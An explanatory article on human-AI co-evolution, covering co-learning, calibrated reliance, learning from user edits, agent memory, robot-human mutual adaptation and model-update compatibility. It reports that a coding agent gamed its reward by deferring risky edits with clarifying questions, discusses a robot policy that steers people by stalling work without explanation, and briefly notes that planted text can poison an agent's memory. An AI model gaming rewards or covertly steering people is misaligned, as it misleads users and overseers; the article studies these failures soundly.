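# Human-AI Co-evolution: How People and AI Systems Improve Together, and When Reliance Becomes Dependence

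## What does it mean for people and AI to improve together?

Human-AI co-evolution happens when people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems change in response to each other over repeated interaction. Researchers have applied the term both to one person working with one program and to whole societies that use systems trained on their own behaviour. At the smaller scale, a human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to complete a task. Such a team can get better at its work over time, but this does not show that its members have also improved, which is harder to establish.

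When a programmer works through a hundred sessions with a coding agent (an AI system that reads files, writes code and runs commands on request), the skills of both can change. The programmer may pick up a new language by reading the agent's code, or lose fluency in a language they no longer write. The agent may become more capable because its developer replaces the underlying model. They can also learn about each other. The programmer finds out which mistakes the agent tends to make, and the agent may keep notes on the project's conventions and the edits the programmer rejected. They may also divide the work differently. A programmer who approved every edit in the fifth session may, by the ninetieth, hand over a whole module and read only the test results.

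Usage data give some idea of where that division lies in practice. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. This compares different people, and Claude rated their expertise from the transcripts, so it cannot show that any single user learned to delegate. An earlier Anthropic study, as described in the press, comes closer to showing change over time. The Decoder reported that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions and give it more freedom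 as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

### Three uses of "co-evolution"

The programmer and the agent are an example of learning within a team, which is the main subject here. The word "co-evolution" also has two other established uses.

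People and AI improving together can refer to a process across populations or to a way of doing AI research. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the first as a feedback loop in which users' choices supply the data for training AI systems, and the trained systems then influence what users choose next. Its main examples are recommenders, the algorithms that suggest videos, products or driving routes. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes that human researchers and AI systems do AI research together so that each raises the other's ability, which it calls co-improvement.

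The population loop differs from the team mainly in scale. *Socioduality* (2026), a framework for describing exchanges between a person and an AI system, warns against reducing co-evolution to sequences between two parties, and adds that such a sequence may leave no durable change. The population loop still affects the team, because developers train coding agents partly on what many people have written and accepted. It has therefore shaped the programmer's agent before the first session begins, and the programmer can do little about that. Co-improvement is also teamwork, but the team's output is a more capable version of one of its members. If the researchers' own understanding falls behind, they lose some of their ability to direct what comes next.

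### From symbiosis to co-learning

For human-AI teams, the most useful definition comes from research on people working with robots. *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) defines co-learning as what happens when people and AI systems work together and, over time, adjust to each other and both learn about the task, themselves, each other, and how to distribute the work. This excludes a person getting used to an unchanging program, as well as a program that adjusts to its user within one conversation and then discards everything. Few studies observe co-learning in this sense. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven.

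The idea of a partnership between unlike members is much older. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes as its model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. Licklider distinguished this symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the "mechanically extended man", the machine only extends the human arm or eye. In the "humanly extended machine", designers have aimed for full automation, and people do the work that could not be automated. In a symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work that prepares the way for insight. Licklider had recorded their own working hours in 1957 and estimated that about 85 percent of their "thinking" time went into getting ready to think.

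Coding agents largely fit this division of labour, with people doing most of the planning and the agent most of the execution. But symbiosis differs from co-learning in two ways. First, Licklider described people as able to reprogram themselves as circumstances require and computers as bound by their programming, so the human does nearly all the adapting. Second, the fig tree and the insect in his analogy depend on each other completely. Licklider considered that a strength of the partnership, whereas much current research on AI treats a person's inability to manage without the system as a possible harm.

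Researchers have also long disagreed about whether "partner" is the right word. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the dispute to the contrast between Licklider's computer as colleague and the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 programme of tools for augmenting human intellect. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart and recommends building "supertools", because he thinks calling AI a teammate obscures who is responsible. The objection matters more for design and accountability than for measurement, since a tool that stores its user's preferences changes through use whatever it is called.

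### Why higher output is not enough

If the programmer and the agent finish more tasks in their hundredth session than in their first, they may have learned to work together, or the developer may have released a better model in the meantime. Real usage data are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, but both the users and the product changed during that period. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic observed its agent working alone for longer stretches, the company pointed to a combination of growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements.

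Telling these explanations apart requires at least four measurements: how well the team performs, how well the AI performs alone, how well the person performs once the AI is removed, and how much each partner knows about the other. The hypothetical figures below show three histories that end with the same team output.

| Percent, on comparable tasks | At the start | Later: both improve | Later: only the AI improves | Later: the AI improves, the programmer declines |
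|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the team completes | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tasks the agent completes alone | 45 | 60 | 76 | 84 |
| Tasks the programmer completes unaided | 50 | 62 | 50 | 38 |
| Agent errors the programmer foresees | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| Programmer's preferences the agent follows unprompted | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A manager who sees only team output cannot distinguish the three cases. In the last column, the team completes a third more tasks than it used to, but the agent would do better alone, so the programmer's involvement lowers the result. An increase in the agent's own score is evidence of mutual adaptation only if it came from working with this programmer, since a new release from the developer would also raise the score.

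An experiment with the board game Othello shows that people's scores with AI help are not a reliable measure of how well they perform alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave 111 people an end-game puzzle and a chat assistant that had access to the best next move. Another 100 people played without help. The assisted players finished with 27.26 discs on average, against 21.52 for the others. On two similar puzzles that everyone then played alone, the advantage shrank to a quarter of a disc, which is indistinguishable from zero. The previously assisted players still rated their success on the unaided round higher than the comparison group did, so people's own impressions are a poor substitute for testing them. Among the assisted players who finished every round, those who scored higher with the assistant tended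 to score lower without it. That correlation does not establish that the help did damage, because weaker players may have relied on the assistant more, and the experiment did not test the effects of repeated use over many sessions.

A programmer who slows down when an AI agent is unavailable may have lost skill, or may only be missing a useful tool, as an accountant would miss a spreadsheet. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) stresses this distinction and proposes comparing people with different histories of interaction, since anyone's ability may change over a year for reasons unrelated to AI. The programmer would best be compared with a similar programmer who spent the same hundred sessions working alone, or with an agent that helped in a different way.

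Knowledge of the partner is the least familiar of the four quantities, but there is good evidence that it is distinct from skill at the task. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. They estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with the AI. The two abilities were related but far from identical, with a correlation of at most 0.64. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it but were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann found that people adapted to the models but saw little sign of the models adapting to people. They infer this lack of adaptation from the absence of certain statistical patterns, and the models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, which are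 now old, so the conclusion may not extend to agents that keep notes on their users.

Understanding a partner better does not necessarily improve a team's performance either. In the experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues, people worked with a robot to search for earthquake victims in a simulation. Exercises designed to promote learning improved people's understanding of the robot but did not improve the team's performance.

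*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that most existing measures cover only the immediate result of the work or the user's satisfaction with it. Even the four quantities omit a distinction that *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) draws between what a person can do afterwards and what the work leaves behind for later inspection and reuse, such as documented code. A team may accumulate a lot of reusable work while its human member learns nothing.

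### Complementarity, trust and reliance

The first three quantities also define complementarity. If *H*, *A* and *T* are the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same tasks, complementarity means that *T* is greater than both *H* and *A*. Many teams score higher than the human alone but not higher than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found across 106 experiments that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Those experiments used older systems, so their average may not hold for current ones, but the same test still applies.

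Complementarity can also disappear without any change in the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model that sorts teams into three regions by who gets the most answers right. The team does best in the complementarity region, the person working without help in the impairment region, and the AI alone in the automation region. A team's region depends on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the human's. When applied to workers using GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the model places GPT-4o in the automation region and the weaker Llama on the border between automation and complementarity, even though the workers behaved almost identically with both. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, however, people working with GPT-4o outscored it, so a single analysis is not enough to establish whether people and an AI are complementary.

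Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or leaving a task to the system. Trust is an attitude that guides this behavior but doesn't determine it. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. The review defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes an autopilot supervised by a pilot. Full automation is a narrower term for cases where the AI does the task and makes the decisions without needing any human contribution.

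People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Calibrated reliance means relying on the AI where it is likely to be right, or better than the person, and not elsewhere. The programmer does this by applying what they know about their AI partner, but each new model release can make that calibration out of date.

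### Is human development a goal or a means?

Even if all four quantities were known, people would still disagree about which of them ought to rise. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evolution Should be Treated as a Goal in Human-AI Co-Evolution*, argue that most work on AI aims at smarter models, and that human development should be a goal of co-evolution, not only a means to better AI. The abilities they want people to develop change as people delegate more, from judging a single answer to setting the rules for a whole system of agents. This is a position paper, and no experiment could settle its central claim because the claim is about values.

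The opposing view is that only results matter. Something like it is built into common practice. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, objects that the dominant way of evaluating AI measures autonomous performance and so implicitly aims to replace people. Still, there is a serious case for judging AI only by results. A patient wants the correct diagnosis and cares little whether the doctor could have reached it unaided. People have also long given up skills to reliable tools without regret. In Anthropic's data, users outside the software professions reached verified success in 29 percent of the sessions that produced code, compared with 34 percent for software workers. Many people in the first group presumably got programs they needed without learning to program, and it is hard to say what they lost.

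For now, the two views often recommend the same thing. The same data show novices reaching verified success in 15 percent of sessions and users of intermediate or greater expertise in 28 to 33 percent. Where a person's knowledge improves the output this much, even someone who cares only about output has a reason to maintain it. The views may recommend different things once the AI alone outperforms the team. Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he regarded symbiosis as an interim that might last "10 or 500" years. After that interim, anyone who holds that human development is a goal in itself will have to defend it on grounds other than better output, such as the need to notice when the system is wrong, the ability to stop it, or the value people place on being capable.

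## How do a person and an AI adapt to each other, step by step?

A person and an AI system adapt to each other at two speeds. During a session, the AI repeatedly chooses whether to act, ask or wait, and the person decides what to do with the result. Over many sessions, both can change how they make these choices. Moghaddam and Alipour combine a fast loop and a slow loop in one reference model. Most of its parts exist in published systems, but their review found few that connect them.

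### The fast loop and the slow loop

In the fast loop, the AI observes the person and the task, works out what is happening, estimates how uncertain that assessment is, and decides whether to intervene. In the slow loop, the system evaluates the outcome and both partners adapt. The AI may get a new setting, a new rule or a retrained model, while the person adapts through whatever they have learned about the work and the AI.

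Moghaddam and Alipour illustrate the model with an imagined factory aisle that workers share with robots carrying parts. Someone near a robot calls out "wait", which may be meant for the robot, a colleague or nobody in particular. The robot asks one clarifying question instead of guessing. When it cannot predict where a technician is heading, it leaves them more room. It explains its next move to an operator in their second week but stays silent with a veteran, who doesn't need the explanation. The slow loop covers shifts and months. If an operator repeatedly waves the robot aside at the handover point, the system treats these overrides as a preference about pacing and adjusts. Meanwhile, the operators learn where robots give way and may stop looking up, so the system also has to watch for complacency that it is causing.

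Both loops use a shared store, which Moghaddam and Alipour call Collaboration Knowledge. It contains models of each user and of the team, records of how well the AI's confidence has matched its accuracy, the rules for intervening, the history of interactions and the version of each AI model. The coding agent's notes on the project and on rejected edits would belong here, along with a record of which model release produced each edit. Most of what the programmer has learned about the agent is in the programmer's head, so a software update cannot change it.

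In the reference model, the system also tries out a new policy alongside the current one, activates it only after it passes a check, and can reverse it later. Moghaddam and Alipour found that published work on adaptive AI rarely specifies how a system would do these things.

### How the AI learns from corrections

People who use a writing or coding assistant already correct its drafts, so their edits provide evidence of what they want without extra work. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, a system that learns from these edits without changing the underlying language model. After a substantial edit, the model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points", and the system stores this with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives,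 the system retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. If the user then changes little or nothing, the system stores the description it just used.

In a test of 200 rounds per task, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant given the true preferences would have reduced it by about 86 and 94 percent. Two simpler methods, which inferred a single preference for all documents, led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all. A correction is therefore only useful if the system can also identify which situations it applies to. The experiment covers only the AI's side of mutual adaptation, because the "user" was GPT-4 following fixed instructions, so its preferences never changed and it did not adjust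 to the assistant.

Edits can also be used to train the model. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) identifies three kinds of feedback in them: the corrected text is an example to imitate, the correction shows that the user prefers the new version to the original, and the amount of editing gives a score. It also notes that the people who made the edits may not be the ones who later use the model.

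Users often reply to a poor answer instead of editing it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these replies into a training signal. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The researchers give the same model the original question together with the complaint, and calculate how likely it now finds each token (a word or fragment of a word) of its first answer. The training signal for a token is

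log P(token | conversation and reply) − log P(token | conversation).

If the reply lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, for instance, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely in similar situations. If the reply raises the probability, training makes the token more likely. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised the score of one small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers to a reference model's. An even smaller model improved on the same test but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. These gains come from many people's replies, and the method's ability to adapt a model to one individual was tested only with simulated users.

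Companies already train AI systems on data from live use. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and its system for suggesting a programmer's next edit handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Cursor trains the system on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar process for Cursor's coding agent. In about five hours, the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

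The same account shows how this kind of learning can go wrong. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the agent's edits, and the agent was not penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The robot in the factory aisle also asks a question when it is uncertain, and a user might not be able to tell the two behaviours apart. Cursor noticed the problem because the overall rate of editing was falling, and changed the reward.

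An AI can also be prepared for differences between people before it works with any of them. Moghaddam and Alipour mention training a system with a sample of partners, or with partners who themselves adapt, so that it does not learn to work with only one kind of person. Realistic partners are hard to find, however. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and that simulated users inevitably introduce errors.

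### What an agent remembers about its user

Most assistants carry what they have learned about a user into the next session as text. *PersistBench* (2026) describes how this usually works. The assistant extracts short statements about the user, either after each message or at the end of a session, and includes them in the prompt in the next session. Many deployed systems include every statement, even those unrelated to the new request.

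Storing a fact does not guarantee that the assistant will use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, first asking directly for each fact, such as whether the user has an allergy, and then setting a task in which the fact should matter but was not mentioned. In the paper's example, an assistant learns of a peanut allergy while polishing an email, stores it correctly, and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. Rates were lowest for health and therapy preferences, where mistakes matter most. Recall was also unreliable when a user had mentioned something only in passing, falling from 99 percent to 49 percent for the same model. Newer models may do better, but asking an assistant what it remembers still does not show whether it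 will act on that information.

Assistants can also apply a memory where it is irrelevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored notes about a user's personality, for example that the user was impatient or careful with money, then set them tasks where the notes were irrelevant. The notes changed the settings the agents chose when they called other software. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 38 to 83 percent, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the notes were neutral. The researchers refined their scenarios to provoke this failure, so the figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully prevented the failure.

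Even a well-chosen memory can go out of date, and the agent then has to decide what a change in the user's behaviour means. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has recorded a preference for detailed technical explanations and then sees signs that the user wants something else. The user may have become a manager, or may just have made a sarcastic remark after one long answer. The new evidence may also come from someone else, because web pages and shared documents enter an agent's memory too, and an attacker can plant text in them. If an agent adapts quickly to everything in its history, anyone who can add to that history can manipulate it.

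Researchers have proposed both automatic and human checks. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses people's judgements to train a model of when a memory should affect an answer. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) recommends giving users control over updates, partly because memories accumulate repetitions and invented details as a language model summarises them again and again. This control is easier when the memory is readable. In Gao and colleagues' system, a user can open a learned preference and correct it, which is not possible when training has spread the preference across a model's weights.

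### How people learn where the AI fails

People adapt to an AI largely by learning when to believe it. They form expectations about which kinds of input the AI will get right, which researchers call a mental model. People can form one without understanding how the AI works. For example, a doctor may notice over a year that a system's predictions are dependable for elderly patients.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game that isolates this kind of learning. Players decide whether objects on an assembly line are defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The game assigns the correct answers at random, so nobody can become good at the task itself, but Marvin's mistakes follow a pattern, such as failing on every blue square. A player who accepts Marvin's advice gains 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 if it is wrong.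 The player can instead have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin is right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and players can make money only by learning when Marvin fails.

Players found this easier when the failures depended on only a few features and occurred consistently. That is discouraging for people who use language models, because the models' mistakes can depend on many details of a request and may vary from one attempt to the next.

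Feedback alone may not be enough either. Van den Bosch and colleagues distinguish emergent learning, which happens in the course of the work, from intentional learning, which happens in situations designed for it. In emergent learning, a person might notice that a robot is struggling, help it, and do the same again if that works. In intentional learning, the team might stop so that one partner can explain what it did. Van den Bosch and colleagues argue that changing one's behaviour may solve the immediate problem without producing learning, which requires reflection on why the change worked. A programmer who rewords a request until the agent's code passes its tests has adapted, but may still not know which future requests will fail. Earlier studies that the researchers cite found that people generally need several encounters before they begin to adapt.

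### A robot that estimates whether its partner will change

Partners who adapt at the same time can get in each other's way, as when two pedestrians meet on a narrow pavement and keep stepping to the same side. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents a mathematical model of such situations.

In the main example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot does better facing the door because its sensor then has a clear view, but the person may prefer to carry the table the other way round. If they turn it in opposite directions, the table does not move. The model assumes that people have bounded memory and base each choice on only the last few steps. A person's adaptability is the probability, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), that they switch to the robot's method after seeing it follow a different one from theirs.

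The robot does not know the person's adaptability at first. It assigns probabilities to a range of possible values, updates them after each of the person's actions, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. One policy can therefore work with many kinds of partner. The robot keeps to its own method if the person is adaptable and otherwise follows the person's.

A simplified example with invented scores shows why that choice matters. Each round, the pair scores 10 points if both use the robot's method, 6 if both use the person's method, and nothing if they use different methods. Five rounds remain, and the person starts with their own method.

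| Expected points | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot complies | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Robot insists, adaptability 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 30.6 |
| Robot insists, adaptability 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 4.88 | 5.90 | 16.4 |

If the person switches with probability 0.5 after each disagreement, insisting is very slightly better than complying. If the probability is 0.2, insisting loses almost half the points. The robot estimates this probability from the person's reactions. Suppose it considers 0.5 and 0.2 equally likely at first. If the person does not switch after one disagreement, the robot becomes 62 percent sure that the value is 0.2, and after three such disagreements it is 80 percent sure. A partner that expects to work with someone for a long time has more reason to push them early on. With twenty rounds left, insisting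 is worth about 151 points even if the person switches with probability 0.2, while complying is worth 120.

When the robot insists, it steers the person by holding up the work until they change their method, without telling them why its own is better. This is justified only if the robot's method really is better, which the model cannot establish because the designers supply the payoffs. If the designers get the payoffs wrong, the same policy steers people towards worse results.

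In an online experiment with 69 participants, 57 percent of those who worked with the adaptive robot switched to its method, compared with 26 percent of those whose robot had first learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that always insisted. The experiment used short videos, and the researchers had arranged the table to make the worse method look attractive, so it provides little evidence about steering in long working relationships.

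Two follow-up experiments tested what happens when people meet the robot again. In the first, with 43 participants, those who had kept to their own method came to trust the robot more, which the researchers expected to make them more willing to adapt. Only 13 percent of them switched in the second half, because they had finished the task their own way and had become more confident in it. In the second, participants moved from carrying the table to passing the robot in a hallway, and 79 percent of those who had held out the first time held out again. Some explained that they knew the robot would eventually give way. They were right, and this knowledge made the robot's policy less effective. Participants' willingness to adapt seems to have depended on what they had learned about the robot, whereas the mathematical model treats adaptability as a fixed trait.

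People who began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to adapt to it. Steering may therefore work best on the people least inclined to object when the robot is wrong. Instead of pushing people to adapt, a robot can show them what it can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models how a person's expectations of a robot change over time. The robot chooses between revealing its capabilities and taking the best action given what the person currently knows. In an experiment, teams using this method performed better than teams whose robot assumed that the person would adapt completely.

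### Why a more accurate AI can harm the team

A person's mental model of an AI is based on their experience with it so far. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) showed that an update can make a team less accurate even when it makes the AI more accurate, because the new version makes mistakes in cases where the person has learned to expect it to be right.

Suppose version 1 of an AI is right in 90 of every 100 cases. The other ten are all of one type, which the person recognises and handles without the AI, getting nine of them right. Version 2 is right in 95 cases, but its five errors are of other types. The person doesn't notice the change, so they keep handling the original type themselves and relying on the AI for the rest.

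| Out of 100 cases | Version 1 | Version 2, old habit | Version 2, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone is right | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Person accepts the AI's answer, and it is right | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Person decides alone, and is right | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Team is right | 99 | 94 | 99.5 |

The team's score falls from 99 to 94, below the AI's own 95, so complementarity is lost although the person is as skilled as before. The last column shows the score if the person learns to recognise the new failures and handles them equally well. Compared with before the update, the team loses five correct answers per hundred cases while the old habit lasts and gains half an answer per hundred afterwards. If relearning takes 100 cases, the team needs another 1,000 to break even.

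Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in their assembly-line game. Halfway through its 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. For some players, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had misjudged, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These players earned more. For others, the update introduced new kinds of failure, and they did worse than players whose AI had not improved, because they had to relearn when it would fail.

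The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the worked case it is 85 out of 90, or 94 percent. Ordinary training does nothing to keep this number high. When Bansal and colleagues retrained simple statistical models on more data, one that predicts deaths in hospital became more accurate overall, but its compatibility with the earlier version was only 40 percent. They propose adding a penalty to the training objective:

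total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

Raising λ increases the penalty for new errors. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required giving up more accuracy.

Developers could instead tell people what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that this will always be practical, since updates may be frequent and the changes too complicated to summarise. Both problems have grown since 2019. Cursor can release a new version of its coding agent several times a day. Each change may be small, but programmers have little time to learn how any one version behaves. The company's published measurements cover users' reactions to the agent's work, but not whether programmers can still predict its mistakes.

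An agent that remembers its user can also change between releases, because a new note in its memory may alter its choices in unrelated tasks, as in the experiments by Dabas and colleagues. A penalty on new errors during training does not cover these changes. To detect them, developers would have to rerun tasks the agent used to get right, with the user's current memory in place.

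## Have people and AI been shown to improve together?

Researchers have rarely measured whether a person and an AI system both become more capable by working together. Two research groups report gains for both the person and the AI, one in sorting messages on hacker forums and the other in recognising emotions. Most other evidence concerns only one of the two.

The necessary studies seem to be uncommon. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 7 show people and AI adapting to each other, 12 show only people adapting, 8 show only the AI adapting, and 23 show neither adapting. Only 11 of the 50 observe the partners for more than one episode. They chose the works to cover the range of known mechanisms, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

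Not all of the seven are about improvement. One, Pedreschi and colleagues' theory of population-wide feedback, concerns whole societies. In another, an AI mediator drafts statements for a divided group, and the statements and the group's positions influence each other over several rounds. The mediator and the group both adapt, but neither has to get better at anything. A third, a 2026 system called SIL, takes instructions in ordinary language and asks for clarification, so that its beliefs and the user's can adjust to each other. Agreeing on what an instruction means may make a team faster without raising either partner's ability.

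Many experiments also give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of human-AI teams and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as feedback after each trial on whether they were right. Teams tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback.

### A rescue team with a scripted robot

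Van den Bosch and colleagues designed their rescue experiment to study co-learning. Each of the 45 participants worked with a simulated robot to search buildings after an earthquake and carry victims to a command post. Participants used the arrow keys to move a figure around a grid and exchanged preset messages with the robot in a chat window. Each pair worked through one introductory area, two training areas and one test area.

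The researchers gave each partner information that the other lacked, so that each had something to learn. Participants knew that mud slows movement and that a severely wounded victim needs two carriers, but the robot's program initially accounted for neither. The robot's program, in turn, handled jammed doors, which two partners have to lift together, and aftershocks, which slow anyone not standing in a doorway. The robot moved to a doorway shortly before each aftershock, so an observant participant could treat this as a warning.

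For 22 participants, the robot's behaviour was the only clue. The other 23 also received exercises, which the researchers call learning design patterns. If a participant did not take shelter within about five seconds, the robot sent a message that an earthquake was coming. Five seconds later it asked them to walk to the nearest doorway. If that failed too, headquarters asked them why the robot was standing still. Participants in this group could also teach the robot, for example by messaging it that mud would slow it down.

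Afterwards, the researchers tested what people had understood and compared how the teams had performed.

| | Behaviour only | With exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was imminent | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Knew where the robot would take shelter | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Would take shelter in a doorway themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
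| Predicted that an inexperienced robot would cross mud | 8 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Noticed that the robot did not know about joint carrying | 14 of 22 | 14 of 23 |
| Average earthquake hits on the participant | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Average moves through mud by the participant | 24 | 18.2 |
| Average moves through mud by the robot | 4 | 1.2 |

The clearest differences concern earthquakes. The share of people who could foresee one was 42 percentage points higher in the group with the exercises. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 68 points. Many people in the other group thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. Eleven of them took the shaking screen as their warning, but by then the earthquake had started.

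Watching a partner can also lead people to false conclusions. One participant saw the robot walk through mud and assumed that robots were allowed to do so and people were not. Another assumed that the robot would avoid mud without being told. The exercises helped less with questions about what the robot knew. The groups differed in how many people predicted that an inexperienced robot would cross mud, but that difference could be due to chance. In each group, 14 people noticed that the robot did not know about joint carrying.

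Part of the earthquake result is unsurprising, because the robot told one group the answer. The experiment shows that a few well-timed messages can teach people something that most fail to work out by watching. A short briefing before the mission might have done the same, but the researchers did not test one.

Better understanding had little visible effect on team performance. Only the number of earthquake hits differed between the groups by more than chance could easily explain, and the messages included direct requests to take shelter. Every team that finished had saved all the victims, so the number saved could not distinguish the groups.

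But the experiment was too small to rule out other benefits. Participants with exercises averaged about six fewer moves through mud, while individuals varied by about 15 moves around their group's average. If the true difference is six moves, an experiment of this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting it. A four in five chance would take roughly 110 people per group. Participants who received the exercises also reported more mental effort, rating it 9.7 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.6 for the others. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that this effort might improve performance after longer training.

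The study measured only human learning. The researchers scripted the robot's behavior because a robot that really learned from its partner would need much longer exposure. For instance, once the pair had carried one severely wounded victim together, the robot's program made it help with later ones unprompted. Almost every participant gave the cue that triggered this, often just by standing next to a victim. The robot became more useful because of what its partner did, but only in ways its programmers had prepared.

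Gao and colleagues' test of CIPHER has the opposite limitation, since the assistant learned but the user was simulated. Neither experiment paired a person who could learn with an AI that could also learn. Usage data from coding agents cover real people over much longer periods, but the data show how people delegate, not what they can do alone.

### Experts and classifiers that teach each other

*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes Fusion, a system designed so that an expert and a machine-learning model both learn as they classify text messages, such as posts on forums about drug trafficking or hacking. There are too many posts for experts to read, and automatic classifiers often miss context that an expert would recognise. In Fusion, the expert and the model repeatedly exchange feedback about the classifications, and both revise how they distinguish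 the categories.

Suppose the model marks a post as harmless because it contains none of the words the model associates with attacks. The expert corrects the label and points out a slang term, and the model gives that term more weight. In the next cycle, the model flags several posts by an author the expert had dismissed as a boastful amateur. The expert rereads them and may change their idea of how professional hackers write. Ordinary training on human labels doesn't prompt the expert to reconsider in this way, because it treats the expert's answers as correct.

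Te'eni and colleagues developed Fusion through two case studies with experts, then ran two experiments that tracked both human and machine learning over eight cycles. Unlike most of the works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review, their study meets the two requirements of observing both partners and observing them repeatedly.

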